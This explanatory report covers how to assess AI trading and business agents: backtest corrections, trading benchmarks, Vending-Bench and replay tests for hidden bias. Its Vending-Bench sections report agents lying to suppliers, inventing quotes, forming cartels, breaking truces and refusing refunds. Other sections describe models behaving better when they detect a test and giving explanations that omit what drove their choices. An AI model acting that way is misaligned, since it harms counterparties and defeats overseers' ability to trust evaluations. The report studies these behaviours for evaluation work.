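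Fama and French's simulation may be too strict. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, show that it can fail to find skill even when some funds have large true alphas. This happens because a fund with a short history may be undersampled, contributing only a few months to a simulated draw. Such small samples produce extreme t-statistics by chance, so the simulation overstates the effect of luck. Fama and French had expected oversampling and undersampling to roughly balance out. Harvey and Liu also found that an earlier method by Kosowski and colleagues has the opposite fault and too often finds skill when every fund has a true alpha of zero.

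### How many of the winners were lucky

*False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Barras, Scaillet and Wermers, 2010) estimates what share of funds has skill, counting a manager as skilled only if the fund's alpha is positive after costs. In the paper's illustration, 75% of funds have a true alpha of zero, 23% a negative one and 2% a positive one. A two-sided test at the 10% level wrongly classifies 5% of the zero-alpha funds as skilled, which is 3.75% of all funds. It correctly identifies 91% of the skilled funds, or about 1.8% of all funds. Two-thirds of the funds that appear skilled are therefore just lucky.

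The calculation requires the share of zero-alpha funds, which nobody can observe directly, so Barras and colleagues estimate it from p-values. A fund's p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the fund's true alpha were zero. The p-values of zero-alpha funds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of skilled and unskilled funds cluster near 0. If 30% of all funds have p-values above 0.6, nearly all of those will be zero-alpha funds. About 40% of zero-alpha funds should have p-values that high, so zero-alpha funds must make up about 75% of all funds (30% divided by 40%).

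Barras and colleagues applied the method to 2,076 American funds that existed between 1975 and 2006. They classed 75.4% as zero-alpha, 24.0% as unskilled and 0.6% as skilled, though the skilled share was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When they added fees back to returns, the skilled share rose to 9.6%. Most managers who could beat the market therefore worked for funds whose fees were at least as large as the gain.

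The method probably puts too many funds in the zero-alpha group. In *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou ran simulations based on real fund data, and the method classed 65% of funds with true alphas of plus or minus 2% as zero-alpha. Fund returns are so noisy that a modest alpha often produces an unremarkable p-value. A company that applied the method to hundreds of its own trading agents would tend to miss those that lost 2% a year to bad judgement or tampering.

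### Correcting for the number of strategies tried

An AI agent can run many backtests, which are tests of a strategy on past data, before anyone sees a result. If it reports only the best one, the result will look good even if every strategy is worthless. This problem is called backtest overfitting, and it occurs because the best result comes from the strategy whose rules happened to fit noise in the past data.

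Backtests usually report a Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. Multiplying a yearly Sharpe ratio by the square root of the number of years gives an approximate t-statistic. Harvey and Liu's *Backtesting* makes this conversion, then raises the required t-statistic based on how many strategies the researcher tried. A t-statistic of 2 is respectable for a single idea, but someone who tests 100 useless ideas should expect a few to reach it.

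Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, combine this correction with one for returns that don't follow a bell curve. The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) is:

DSR = Φ[ (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃ × SR + ((γ₄ − 1)/4) × SR²) ]

Here SR is the Sharpe ratio per period and T is the number of periods. The skewness γ₃ is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis γ₄ is high when extreme results are common. Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. SR₀ is roughly the best Sharpe ratio that N worthless strategies would produce by luck:

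SR₀ = √V × [ (1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e)) ]

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios of all the strategies tried, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation*, had GPT-4.1 compose 100 trading strategies and tested them on American stocks from 2017 to 2021. The best strategy had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.69, against 1.15 for holding the stocks. The system recorded 102 trials, and for N = 102 the square bracket equals 2.54. The trials' yearly Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of just under 0.5, which gives a threshold of 1.21. The best strategy beat this by 0.48. Over five years the standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is about 1/√5, or 0.45, so the lead is 1.07 standard errors. The DSR is 0.86, below the usual pass mark of 0.95.

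With the same backtest and the same spread among the trials, the verdict depends heavily on how many strategies the agent tried.

| Strategies tried | Threshold | DSR of the best strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | above 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 102 | 1.21 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 1.84 | 0.37 |

Gencay then ran the winning strategy on data from 2022 to 2025, which the model had not used in its search. The strategy's Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18. It earned 4.7% over the four years, while holding the stocks earned 40.8%.

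The count must include every strategy the agent tried. An agent that tried 10,000 strategies and reported 10 would pass easily. Gencay's system prevents this by making the agent run every test through one program that records it. The DSR is one minus a p-value and doesn't account for how rare good strategies are, so a DSR of 0.86 doesn't mean that the strategy has an 86% chance of being good.

The correction for skewness and kurtosis matters most for strategies that make small, steady gains and occasional large losses. Lopez de Prado (2017) discusses a fund with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.59 over two years of monthly returns. If those returns followed a bell curve and the fund were the only one tested, the formula would give 0.98. With a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 10, it gives 0.92, so the fund would no longer pass.

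Another check estimates the probability of backtest overfitting. The analyst divides the history into 16 blocks and goes through all 12,870 ways of choosing 8 of them. For each choice, the analyst finds the strategy that did best in those 8 blocks and looks up its rank in the other 8. The probability is the share of cases in which that strategy ranks in the bottom half. In a separate test on 39 exchange-traded funds, Gencay got a probability of 0.80, and the Sharpe ratio of the agent's best strategy fell from 0.37 to −0.23 on new data. For the strategy with the Sharpe ratio of 1.69, the probability was only 0.01. But that strategy kept its rank because most of the other strategies were losing money, so keeping its rank didn't make it worth buying.

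Gencay's agents found no strategies that passed the tests, even with a second model, Claude Sonnet 5. The tests do not reject everything, though. Holding an S&P 500 fund from 2017 to 2025 gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 1.53. A portfolio with random weights made 23% over the same nine years, so a profit alone is not good evidence of an agent's skill.

### Ninety-one runs of AI traders

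*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, November 2026) presents rta-bench-1, the most thorough test of AI traders that uses these tools. It replays three periods of the American stock market: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rise from January to November 2026. The agent starts with $100,000, may hold at most ten stocks, and pays realistic trading costs. After every fifth trading day, it receives its current holdings and the prices and news for 56 large companies, and can buy or sell.

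Wang ran six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta a total of 91 times. No run had a significant alpha. In the median run, market and style exposures accounted for 78% of the return, measured by the absolute size of its parts.

The regression is needed because low market exposure can look like skill when the market falls. In 2022, an S&P 500 fund lost 18.6%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna lost only 3.7% on average. The agent held much of its money in cash, and its market exposure was just 0.29. After the regression accounted for that exposure, its average alpha was −3.0% a year.

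A single run could hardly have shown a significant alpha, because with about a year of daily returns the standard error was typically 7.2% a year, and alpha had to reach about 14% to be significant. The average alpha over all 91 runs, which is better evidence, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. Agents of this kind are therefore unlikely to have a sizeable positive alpha.

Luck also made it hard to rank the models. Each run had a random seed, a number that set random details such as the stocks' disguised names. Two runs of the same model over the same period that differed only in their seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Repeating a run with the same seed changed the return by 5.4 points, though small code changes may explain part of that. The best and worst models in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so a firm that tried two agents once each and kept the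 winner would often be choosing by luck.

Wang tested small and mid-size models, not the strongest available in November 2026. Each agent made its decisions in a single call, without tools or long-term memory, and saw only public prices and headlines. A stronger model with its own research data might do better, so these results are far from showing that AI agents cannot pick stocks.

### Scoring each trade against random stocks

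A run produces only one yearly return but can contain hundreds of trades. Wang scored each trade by comparing the stock's return over the next five days with that of an S&P 500 fund. A purchase scores well if the stock beats the fund, and a sale if it falls behind. Over 9,101 trades, the average score was −0.10%, with an interval from −0.30% to 0.09%.

Even this comparison can make an agent look more skilled than it is. Stocks the agents bought beat the fund by an average of 1.01% over the next twenty days, but stocks they sold also beat it, by 0.94%. The benchmark used companies that are among America's largest today, so nearly all of them had done well since 2020. This survivorship bias would have made random purchases look skilled too.

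Wang compared each agent's results with what random choices would have earned. For each trade, the program swapped the stock for another from the same sector and kept the day and direction of the trade. If an agent bought one bank on 3 March, the comparison might be a different bank bought on 3 March. Repeating this 1,000 times for a whole run gives the range of scores that an agent picking at random within the same sectors would get. The comparison removes luck that affected the whole market or sector, as well as the advantage of the stock list.

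An agent with no stock-picking skill should average the 50th percentile, and the runs averaged the 54th. Seven of the 91 runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th. We would expect four or five at each end by chance alone.

The comparison tests only the choice between stocks in the same sector. An agent could pass it and still lose money by choosing bad sectors or holding too much cash at the wrong time. In 2020, Wang's agents had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak, 14% at its low and only 42% by the end of June, after most of the rebound. A firm would have to judge such timing separately, which is hard to do from one year of results because crashes are rare.

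### Results that use the future

Look-ahead bias inflates a test result through the use of information that did not exist when the decision was due. Even a minor detail, such as how the tester files the news, can cause it. American stock markets close at 16:00 New York time, and companies often publish their results a few minutes later. If a backtest matches news to prices by date alone, an agent that trades at the 16:00 price can read a headline from 16:05.

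Wang measured the effect on 2026 data with a simple rule that buys a stock when the company beats forecasts or raises its outlook and bets against it after a miss or a cut. The rule earned 32.0 basis points (0.32%) per trade when Wang matched news by date and traded at the close. It lost 6.7 basis points per trade when Wang released each headline at its real publication time and traded at the next opening. The difference came from trades on the 178 headlines published after the close, which appeared to earn 103.0 basis points each under the first method but lost 8.3 under the second.

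A language model may also have memorized price moves from the test period. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved during 20-day windows in 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, and its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25. Hiding company names and dates reduces the problem but may leave clues. In this case memorization did little harm, because showing agents the real names mostly led them to hold more stock and didn't improve their forecasts.

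Statistical corrections do not catch look-ahead bias. Gencay showed this by planting a strategy that used each stock's return for the following day. It had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 in the first period and 51.5 in the second, and its DSR was 1.00. The corrections test whether luck could explain a result, but this result came from leaked returns. Testing on later data didn't help either, since the strategy used the next day's returns there too. A Sharpe ratio of 35 is obviously suspicious, but a smaller leak, such as the one in Wang's news rule, could produce a believable profit.

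The remedy is to control what the agent can see. Gencay's agents could build strategies only from an approved list of inputs, none of which contained future data. Wang checked each run afterwards by replaying the agent's recorded answers in a copy of the market where every price and headline after a chosen day was random. If the agent's inputs up to that day changed, future information must have leaked into them. Wang tested the check by planting leaks. It missed all the one-day leaks in the 2026 runs because the agent hadn't traded on any of the chosen days, but it caught all 48 when Wang switched to days when the agent had traded.

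*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 published studies of AI traders. None fully documented when each piece of information became available, ruled out that the model had memorized data from the test period, or corrected for the number of strategies tried. The review selected studies to cover different designs, so these counts may not represent the whole field.

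Two well-known systems did much worse when tested under different conditions. FinMem, an agent with layered memory, reportedly returned 23% on Microsoft stock. Nguyen and Pham (2026) note in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* that this became a 22% loss when other researchers used a slightly different period and included trading costs. TradingAgents, a team of agents that imitates a trading firm, had reported Sharpe ratios between 5.60 and 8.21 on three rising stocks over three months. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction on five stocks over a year in which the ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after.

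### Seventeen days of live trading

Live trading rules out look-ahead bias, because the future hasn't happened yet. But each day happens only once, so live tests are usually short. For example, the first season of Alpha Arena, run by the research company Nof1, lasted from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Six leading models each received $10,000 to trade contracts on six cryptocurrencies, and they could borrow to enlarge their bets.

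About nine days in, the models from DeepSeek and Qwen had more than doubled their money. Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, wrote a program that traded the same currencies at random, with similar borrowing and a similar number of trades. About 10% of the random traders did as well as the best model, so its result misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, even before accounting for its selection as the best of six. If six random traders acted independently, the chance that at least one would do that well is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. The true figure is probably lower, because traders in the same six currencies tend to win and lose together.

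Then the market turned. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances:

| Model | Final balance |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

Together the models lost about 30% of their money. Ross concluded that none did better than random trading. The season's results also don't show that Qwen's model trades better than OpenAI's. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* warned in advance that early successes might be luck and listed the short period and small sample among the season's flaws.

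The number of decisions overstates the sample size. The models received new data every two or three minutes, so each made thousands of decisions. But Nof1 describes one bitcoin trade that Claude held for almost 16 hours through 443 consecutive decisions to do nothing, which together amount to roughly one bet on the price of bitcoin.

### Corrupted agents with good returns

A lack of skill is weak evidence of tampering. Wang's agents had a slightly negative average alpha although nobody had tampered with them, and Barras and colleagues classed almost a quarter of human-run funds as unskilled after costs. A firm that treated a poor alpha as a sign of tampering would mostly flag agents that were just bad at picking stocks.

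A corrupted agent can also have a positive alpha. Suppose an agent can beat its benchmark by 3% a year, but someone has altered it so that 1% a year leaks to a favoured trading partner. Its alpha is 2%, higher than that of nearly every fund in Fama and French's study. The regression compares the agent with a passive portfolio, but only a comparison with the unaltered agent would show the loss.

Some kinds of misconduct raise alpha directly. An agent that trades on stolen information resembles Gencay's planted strategy, and better information makes its statistics more convincing. Price manipulation, like that in the Wharton simulation, can also raise alpha. The effect on returns has varied in real cases. Altered models at the investment firm Two Sigma raised some clients' returns and lowered others', while a coding error at AXA Rosenberg hurt performance in a way that could be mistaken for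 the effect of a bad market.

Hidden risk is harder to recognise. Suppose an agent earns 0.3% a month by selling insurance against a market crash, but loses half its money if a crash happens, and the chance of a crash is 10% a year. On average it loses about 1.4% a year, but 73% of three-year records would contain no crash and would show a steady gain of 3.6% a year that the usual factors don't explain. The DSR's correction for skewness can't account for the large losses because they aren't in the data yet, so a reviewer would have to look at what the agent holds.

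Small losses on every trade may be undetectable in alpha. If an agent replaces its whole portfolio once a month and loses 5 basis points on each purchase and sale, it loses 1.2% a year. That is a sixth of the standard error in Wang's runs, so by the earlier sample-size formula a firm would need centuries of returns to detect it. Comparing the price of each trade with the market price at the same minute removes most of the noise and could reveal the loss much sooner.

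The bias ratio can help detect one kind of manipulation in investment returns. Some assets have no public price, so whoever values them can turn small losses into small gains. The ratio divides the number of small gains by the number of small losses, where small means within one standard deviation of zero. It is usually close to 1 for a stock index, and a much higher figure suggests that someone is smoothing the results. An honest fund with illiquid assets can also score high, so a high ratio is only a reason to check the valuations.

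Factor exposures may be more useful than alpha for detecting changes to an agent's instructions. Wang added one rule to GPT-5.6 Luna's prompt, telling it to keep 30% of its money in cash when the market looked uncertain or risky. The share it held in stocks fell in all six pairs of runs, by an average of 30.3 percentage points. The effect on returns was too uncertain to measure. A firm that recorded only profits would probably have missed the edit, but one that tracked the share in stocks could have noticed it within weeks. But an edit that swapped one bank's shares for another's would barely change the factor exposures or the cash share.

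## AI agents running simulated shops: profit and conduct

A researcher can run an agent through the same simulated year several times and read everything it wrote, while a firm with a real shop gets only one set of accounts. The best-known simulation is Vending-Bench, made by Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents. It scores agents on the money they make, but the most useful findings for a firm come from what the agents wrote to suppliers and rivals along the way.

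### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, gives an agent $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. The agent searches for suppliers, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the simulation ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, and even honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

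The Vending-Bench 2 score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the simulated year, averaged over five runs. Agents are told that nothing else counts. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, $15,515. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

The balance leaves out the cost of running the model. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Sol's balance averaged $14,428, which was $1,087 less than Astra's. Subtracting the fees reduces that gap to $381.

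In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but each is scored separately. The agents know that their rivals are AI models but see them only under human names.

### What five runs can establish

Results can vary widely between runs of the same model. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reports that, in the original version of the test, the two best models made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs that failed because the agent misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or went into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. These failures showed no clear link to when the model's working memory filled up.

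The current leaderboard shows an unlabelled ± figure beside each average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which set a record in July 2026, averages $11,182 ± $2,094, and the older Claude Opus 4.7 averages $10,937 ± $1,181. If the ± is the standard deviation of the runs, two runs of Opus 5 will end about $2,400 apart on average, almost ten times the $245 gap between the two models. Detecting a true gap of that size would take about 750 runs of each model, by the earlier formula for comparing two groups. Those runs would cost roughly $700,000 in total at $476 each, the fee for the newer Opus 5.5.

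With this much noise, five runs of each model give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap only if it is at least about $3,400. The models in second and eighth place are $3,164 apart, so most of the ranking from second to eighth could be luck. GPT-6 Astra's lead of $4,333 over Opus 5 is about four standard errors and is probably real. But if the ± is already the standard error of the average, that lead is only 1.8 standard errors, and five runs aren't enough to establish which model is first.

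A model's settings can also change its rank. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much better at "High" reasoning effort than at "Max". Andon Labs suspects that the extra reasoning filled the model's memory sooner, so it had to condense its history more than twice as often and lost more information.

### Profit beside conduct

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers. It also joined price agreements with rival agents and broke 11 truces, compared with two for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Over six arena games, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won.

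The record of $11,182 comes from solo runs, as the Japanese news site TechFeed makes clear, although TechRepublic attributes it to this competition. The broken truces can't have contributed to it, because an agent running alone has no rivals. In the arena round of 24 July, Opus 5 finished with about $7,000, slightly behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

The winner also broke agreements. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a TechCrunch report, describes how GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the new price, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty.

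Misconduct doesn't guarantee profit. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of an internal business simulation separate from Vending-Bench, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Yet on Vending-Bench 2, Fable 5 made less than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort, and in the arena it finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. With only 12 runs per model, a gap in cartel counts at least this wide would appear about 10% of the time even if the two models were equally prone to form cartels.

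The table sets the solo balances of five models beside the conduct that Andon Labs reported.

| Model | Average balance | Reported conduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
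| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected cartels |

A firm that compared only balances would find the top two agents similar and miss that one of them lies to its suppliers. A low balance also doesn't show that an agent gave up profit to stay honest. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 fixed prices but found no deception by it. Opus 4.8 did poorly for ordinary reasons, such as leaving the machine mostly empty and paying suppliers about twice what Opus 4.7 did. In one run it sent more than $9,000 to a supplier for a "membership".

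The improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is hard to interpret because Opus 5.5 played only four arena games and faced different rivals. It considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, which is encouraging, but a model that joined a cartel in half of its games would still avoid one in all four about 6% of the time. Its rivals, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, did not collude either, which may explain some of the change.

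### Reading the transcripts

Andon Labs found the misconduct in the agents' emails, notes and written reasoning. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see when it wrote the statement, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

In one run, Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 per soda. Thirteen steps later, it told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a discounted price it had requested and been refused. The new supplier matched the false price. In the accounts, this would look like good purchasing at a lower price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its former distributor's charges. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its own notes.

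The rule for counting lies is cautious and will miss some. An agent could invent a price after the true one had dropped out of its memory, and leave no trace of the intention in its reasoning. A firm can partly avoid this problem by saving every quote and invoice outside the agent and having a program compare them with the prices in the agent's emails. This would also catch honest errors, and it would work whether or not the agent's stated reasons are its real ones. It wouldn't catch an agent that ignores refund requests, so the firm would also need to match complaints with payments.

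Whether such a lie makes a decision corrupted depends on what the firm wants. The false quote saved money on soda, but most firms would object because a supplier who found out might sue or stop dealing with them. Neither consequence appears in a simulation that ends after a year.

### Agents told to care only about money

An agent in Vending-Bench is doing what its instructions reward, since it is told that it will be judged solely on its bank balance. The arena adds pressure. *Andon Labs*, an online profile of the company, quotes an arena prompt warning that only the most profitable agents would keep operating and that the rest would be shut down. The arena's management answered every complaint with the same automatic reply and never intervened. An agent may treat a false quote as a legitimate move in a game, just as people who are honest at work may bluff in poker.

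Some of the agents' reasoning supports this objection. Opus 4.8 noted that the simulation allowed rivals to coordinate prices, and then did so. Fable 5 considered skipping a refund because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway".

The instructions can't fully explain this conduct, because GPT-6 Astra had the same goal, never lied, and made the most money. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It refused when Andon Labs tried to get it to commit insurance fraud. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 decides which acts to refuse based on how easily others could detect them, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

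Real firms also give agents narrow targets, so the results are a fair warning about an agent told little more than to "maximise profit", but they are much weaker evidence about one with explicit limits. TechRepublic cites a different benchmark, on AI managers, in which a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. A firm could run the simulation with its own instructions, including its rules on refunds and false claims, and count how often the agent breaks them.

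### Agents that recognise the test

A model that knows it is being tested may behave better or worse than it would at work, and it may also do the job less well. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news article by 新智元, relays Andon Labs' account of Claude Fable 5.2, which came 12th on Vending-Bench 2 in November 2026. The model recalled the benchmark's paper, including that each product had a preset sensitivity to price. It suspected a set-up when a supplier went bankrupt, and it thought customer complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. Its suspicions were partly right, since the simulation does contain cheating suppliers. Its rank is still poor evidence of how it would run a real shop, where it would have less reason to suspect that a bankruptcy was staged.

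In another test, Fable 5.2 behaved better when told that it was being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often models took a tempting shortcut in a task. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single task, so peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, good conduct in an obvious test would be weak evidence of how Fable 5.2 behaves elsewhere.

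Anthropic tracks how often its models notice a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, a reviewer with access to the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. Cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed those choices. Without knowing the direction and size of the effect, a firm can't correct a test result for it.

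### Real shops

A real shop has real customers and suppliers, so an agent has much less reason to mistake it for a test. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month to see how the simulated results carried over to the physical world. They called the experiment Project Vend.

The researchers later improved the prompts and tools and divided the work among several agents, including a manager named Seymour Cash. IntuitionLabs reports that discounts fell after Seymour Cash arrived, but the manager may not have been the cause. Better prompts could have made the shop agent less generous, as could a tool that showed it what each item had cost, or the staff may have grown tired of haggling with a machine. To separate the effects of the three changes, the researchers would need to test all eight combinations of having and not having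 each one, which is hardly possible with one shop but easy in a simulation. Five simulated years of each combination would make 40 runs, enough to detect an average effect of about $1,500 from any one change if results vary about as much between runs as they did for Opus 5 and Opus 4.7.

The later shops are even harder to compare. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports on a Stockholm café where an agent named Mona received a lease, a budget and full authority over operations. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes another Andon Labs shop with no customers and fast-growing losses. The two differ in trade and location, and each is a single run, as in a live trading contest. According to AI Engineer (2026), both agents also hired people, so staff quality may explain part of either result. A café may also fill up in its first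 weeks because customers are curious about the AI.

Slashdot also mentions an AI-run vending machine that went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked it into giving away all its stock. The cause of this failure is clear from the conversations, but the accounts alone would show only missing stock and no revenue.

In Andon Labs' newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five real online businesses, with $1,000 for each business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money by the end. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, having spent little on advertising and sold nothing. One business that printed funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503. An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten them all, so a ranking over such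 a short period mostly rewards caution. A firm that judged a new purchasing or pricing agent by its first week's profit would also mostly be rewarding caution.

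## Re-running the AI on altered versions of a past case

A firm can test an agent by examining its choices, without waiting for profit figures. In a replay test, the firm restores everything the agent had when it made a past decision, including the quotes, its instructions and its memory, and runs the agent many times. The firm then changes one detail that shouldn't matter, such as a supplier's name or the order of the bids, and repeats the same number of runs. Freight rates and supplier failures come after the choice, so they add no noise to the comparison. The remaining randomness comes from the agent itself, and more replays reduce its effect.

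### Four hundred replays under each name

Suppose the manufacturer suspects that its purchasing agent favours supplier B. It replays one order 400 times with the original quotes, and B wins 60% of the time. It then puts B's quote under the name of D, a similar supplier that didn't bid, and replays the order another 400 times. The same quote now wins 50% of the time. The standard error of the gap is:

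√(0.6 × 0.4/400 + 0.5 × 0.5/400) = 0.035

The 10-percentage-point gap is about 2.9 standard errors. If the name had no effect, a gap this wide would arise by chance about 4 times in 1,000. With 400 replays of each version, the firm has about 80% power to detect a 10-point gap. It would need nearly 1,600 replays of each to detect a 5-point gap with the same power.

The firm could probably finish the 800 replays in a day. If it relied on final costs instead, with noise of 10% of the budget, it would need 196 completed contracts to detect even a bias that added 2% to every contract. A firm that signs a few large contracts a year would need decades to complete that many.

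The replays must be able to produce different results. If the agent always picks its most likely answer, 400 replays may all give the same result, and the firm has to replay many different orders instead.

### How many orders to replay

Even 800 varied replays of one order show only how the agent treats that order. Suppose the effect of B's name varies between orders with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. An estimate of the average effect from one order would then have a standard error of about 20 points, however many times the firm replayed it. Running each version once on 400 different orders would cut the standard error to about 3.7 points.

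When each order has one replay per version, the firm can use McNemar's test, which counts only the orders where the choice changed. If the AI chooses B's quote only under B's name in 60 orders and only under D's name in 30, the difference is (60 − 30)/√(60 + 30), or 3.2 standard errors. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used this test on seven models that made hiring, loan and university admission decisions. A separate language model read 30 sample cases and proposed details that might affect the decisions, and their program then wrote altered versions of up to 2,500 cases.

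The altered cases revealed influences that the models' explanations left out. When one sentence in a loan application said the applicant belonged to a minority religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved 3.7 percentage points more applications. It cited religion in only 12% of the answers where its decision changed. In the rest, it described the same debts as manageable or too high. A firm that only asked its purchasing agent why it chose B could get an equally plausible explanation that never mentioned the name.

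Testing many details creates false alarms, so Arcuschin and colleagues divided the 5% threshold by the number of details they tested. If the manufacturer tested 20 details, it would need a gap of about 3.0 standard errors, and its result of 2.9 would fall just short. The manufacturer could then retest that detail with new replays.

### Turning choices into money

The simplest way to estimate the cost is to multiply the change in how often the AI chooses B by the difference in expected cost. In the earlier example, the order had an expected cost of £106,000 with B and £104,200 with A. If A would otherwise have won every extra order that went to B, B's name adds 0.10 × £1,800 = £180 to the expected cost of the order, with a 95% interval of about £57 to £303. It would take about 24,000 contracts to detect an average loss of £180 from their final costs.

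That interval covers only the randomness of the replays. The £1,800 also depends on someone's judgement of how likely each supplier was to fail. If A's chance of failure was 5% rather than 2%, the two suppliers had the same expected cost and the agent's preference for B's name cost nothing. If B was the better choice, the preference saved money on this order, although the agent still had a bad reason for it.

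The firm can also measure how much extra B could charge before losing its advantage, by raising B's quote in the replays until B wins only 50% of the time. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) applied a similar method to AI shopping agents in 113,472 trials in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They showed each agent two matched products, either headphones or coffee machines, and added a sales message to one description. They then raised that product's price in steps until the agent chose it only half the time. The table gives results for GPT-4o choosing headphones.

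| Message | Share of choices at equal prices | Premium at which the share falls to half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few left in stock | 95% | 1.6% |
| Best-seller with over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
| Nine in ten buyers keep it (the rival's text says one in ten returns it) | 72% | 22.3% |

A reviewer who only counted choices would rank the stock warning above the message about returns, even though the returns message could let a seller charge a far higher premium. The premium is the most a seller could add to the price, so it may be much more than the buyer has actually lost.

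The premium also depends on how sensitive the agent is to price. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing some products at more than double the price, largely because it hardly reacted to prices. The estimates are rougher than you might expect from 113,472 trials, because each test repeated the same six pairs of products. For the best-seller message, the premium ranged from 10% for one pair to over 26% for another.

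### Experiments on purchasing agents

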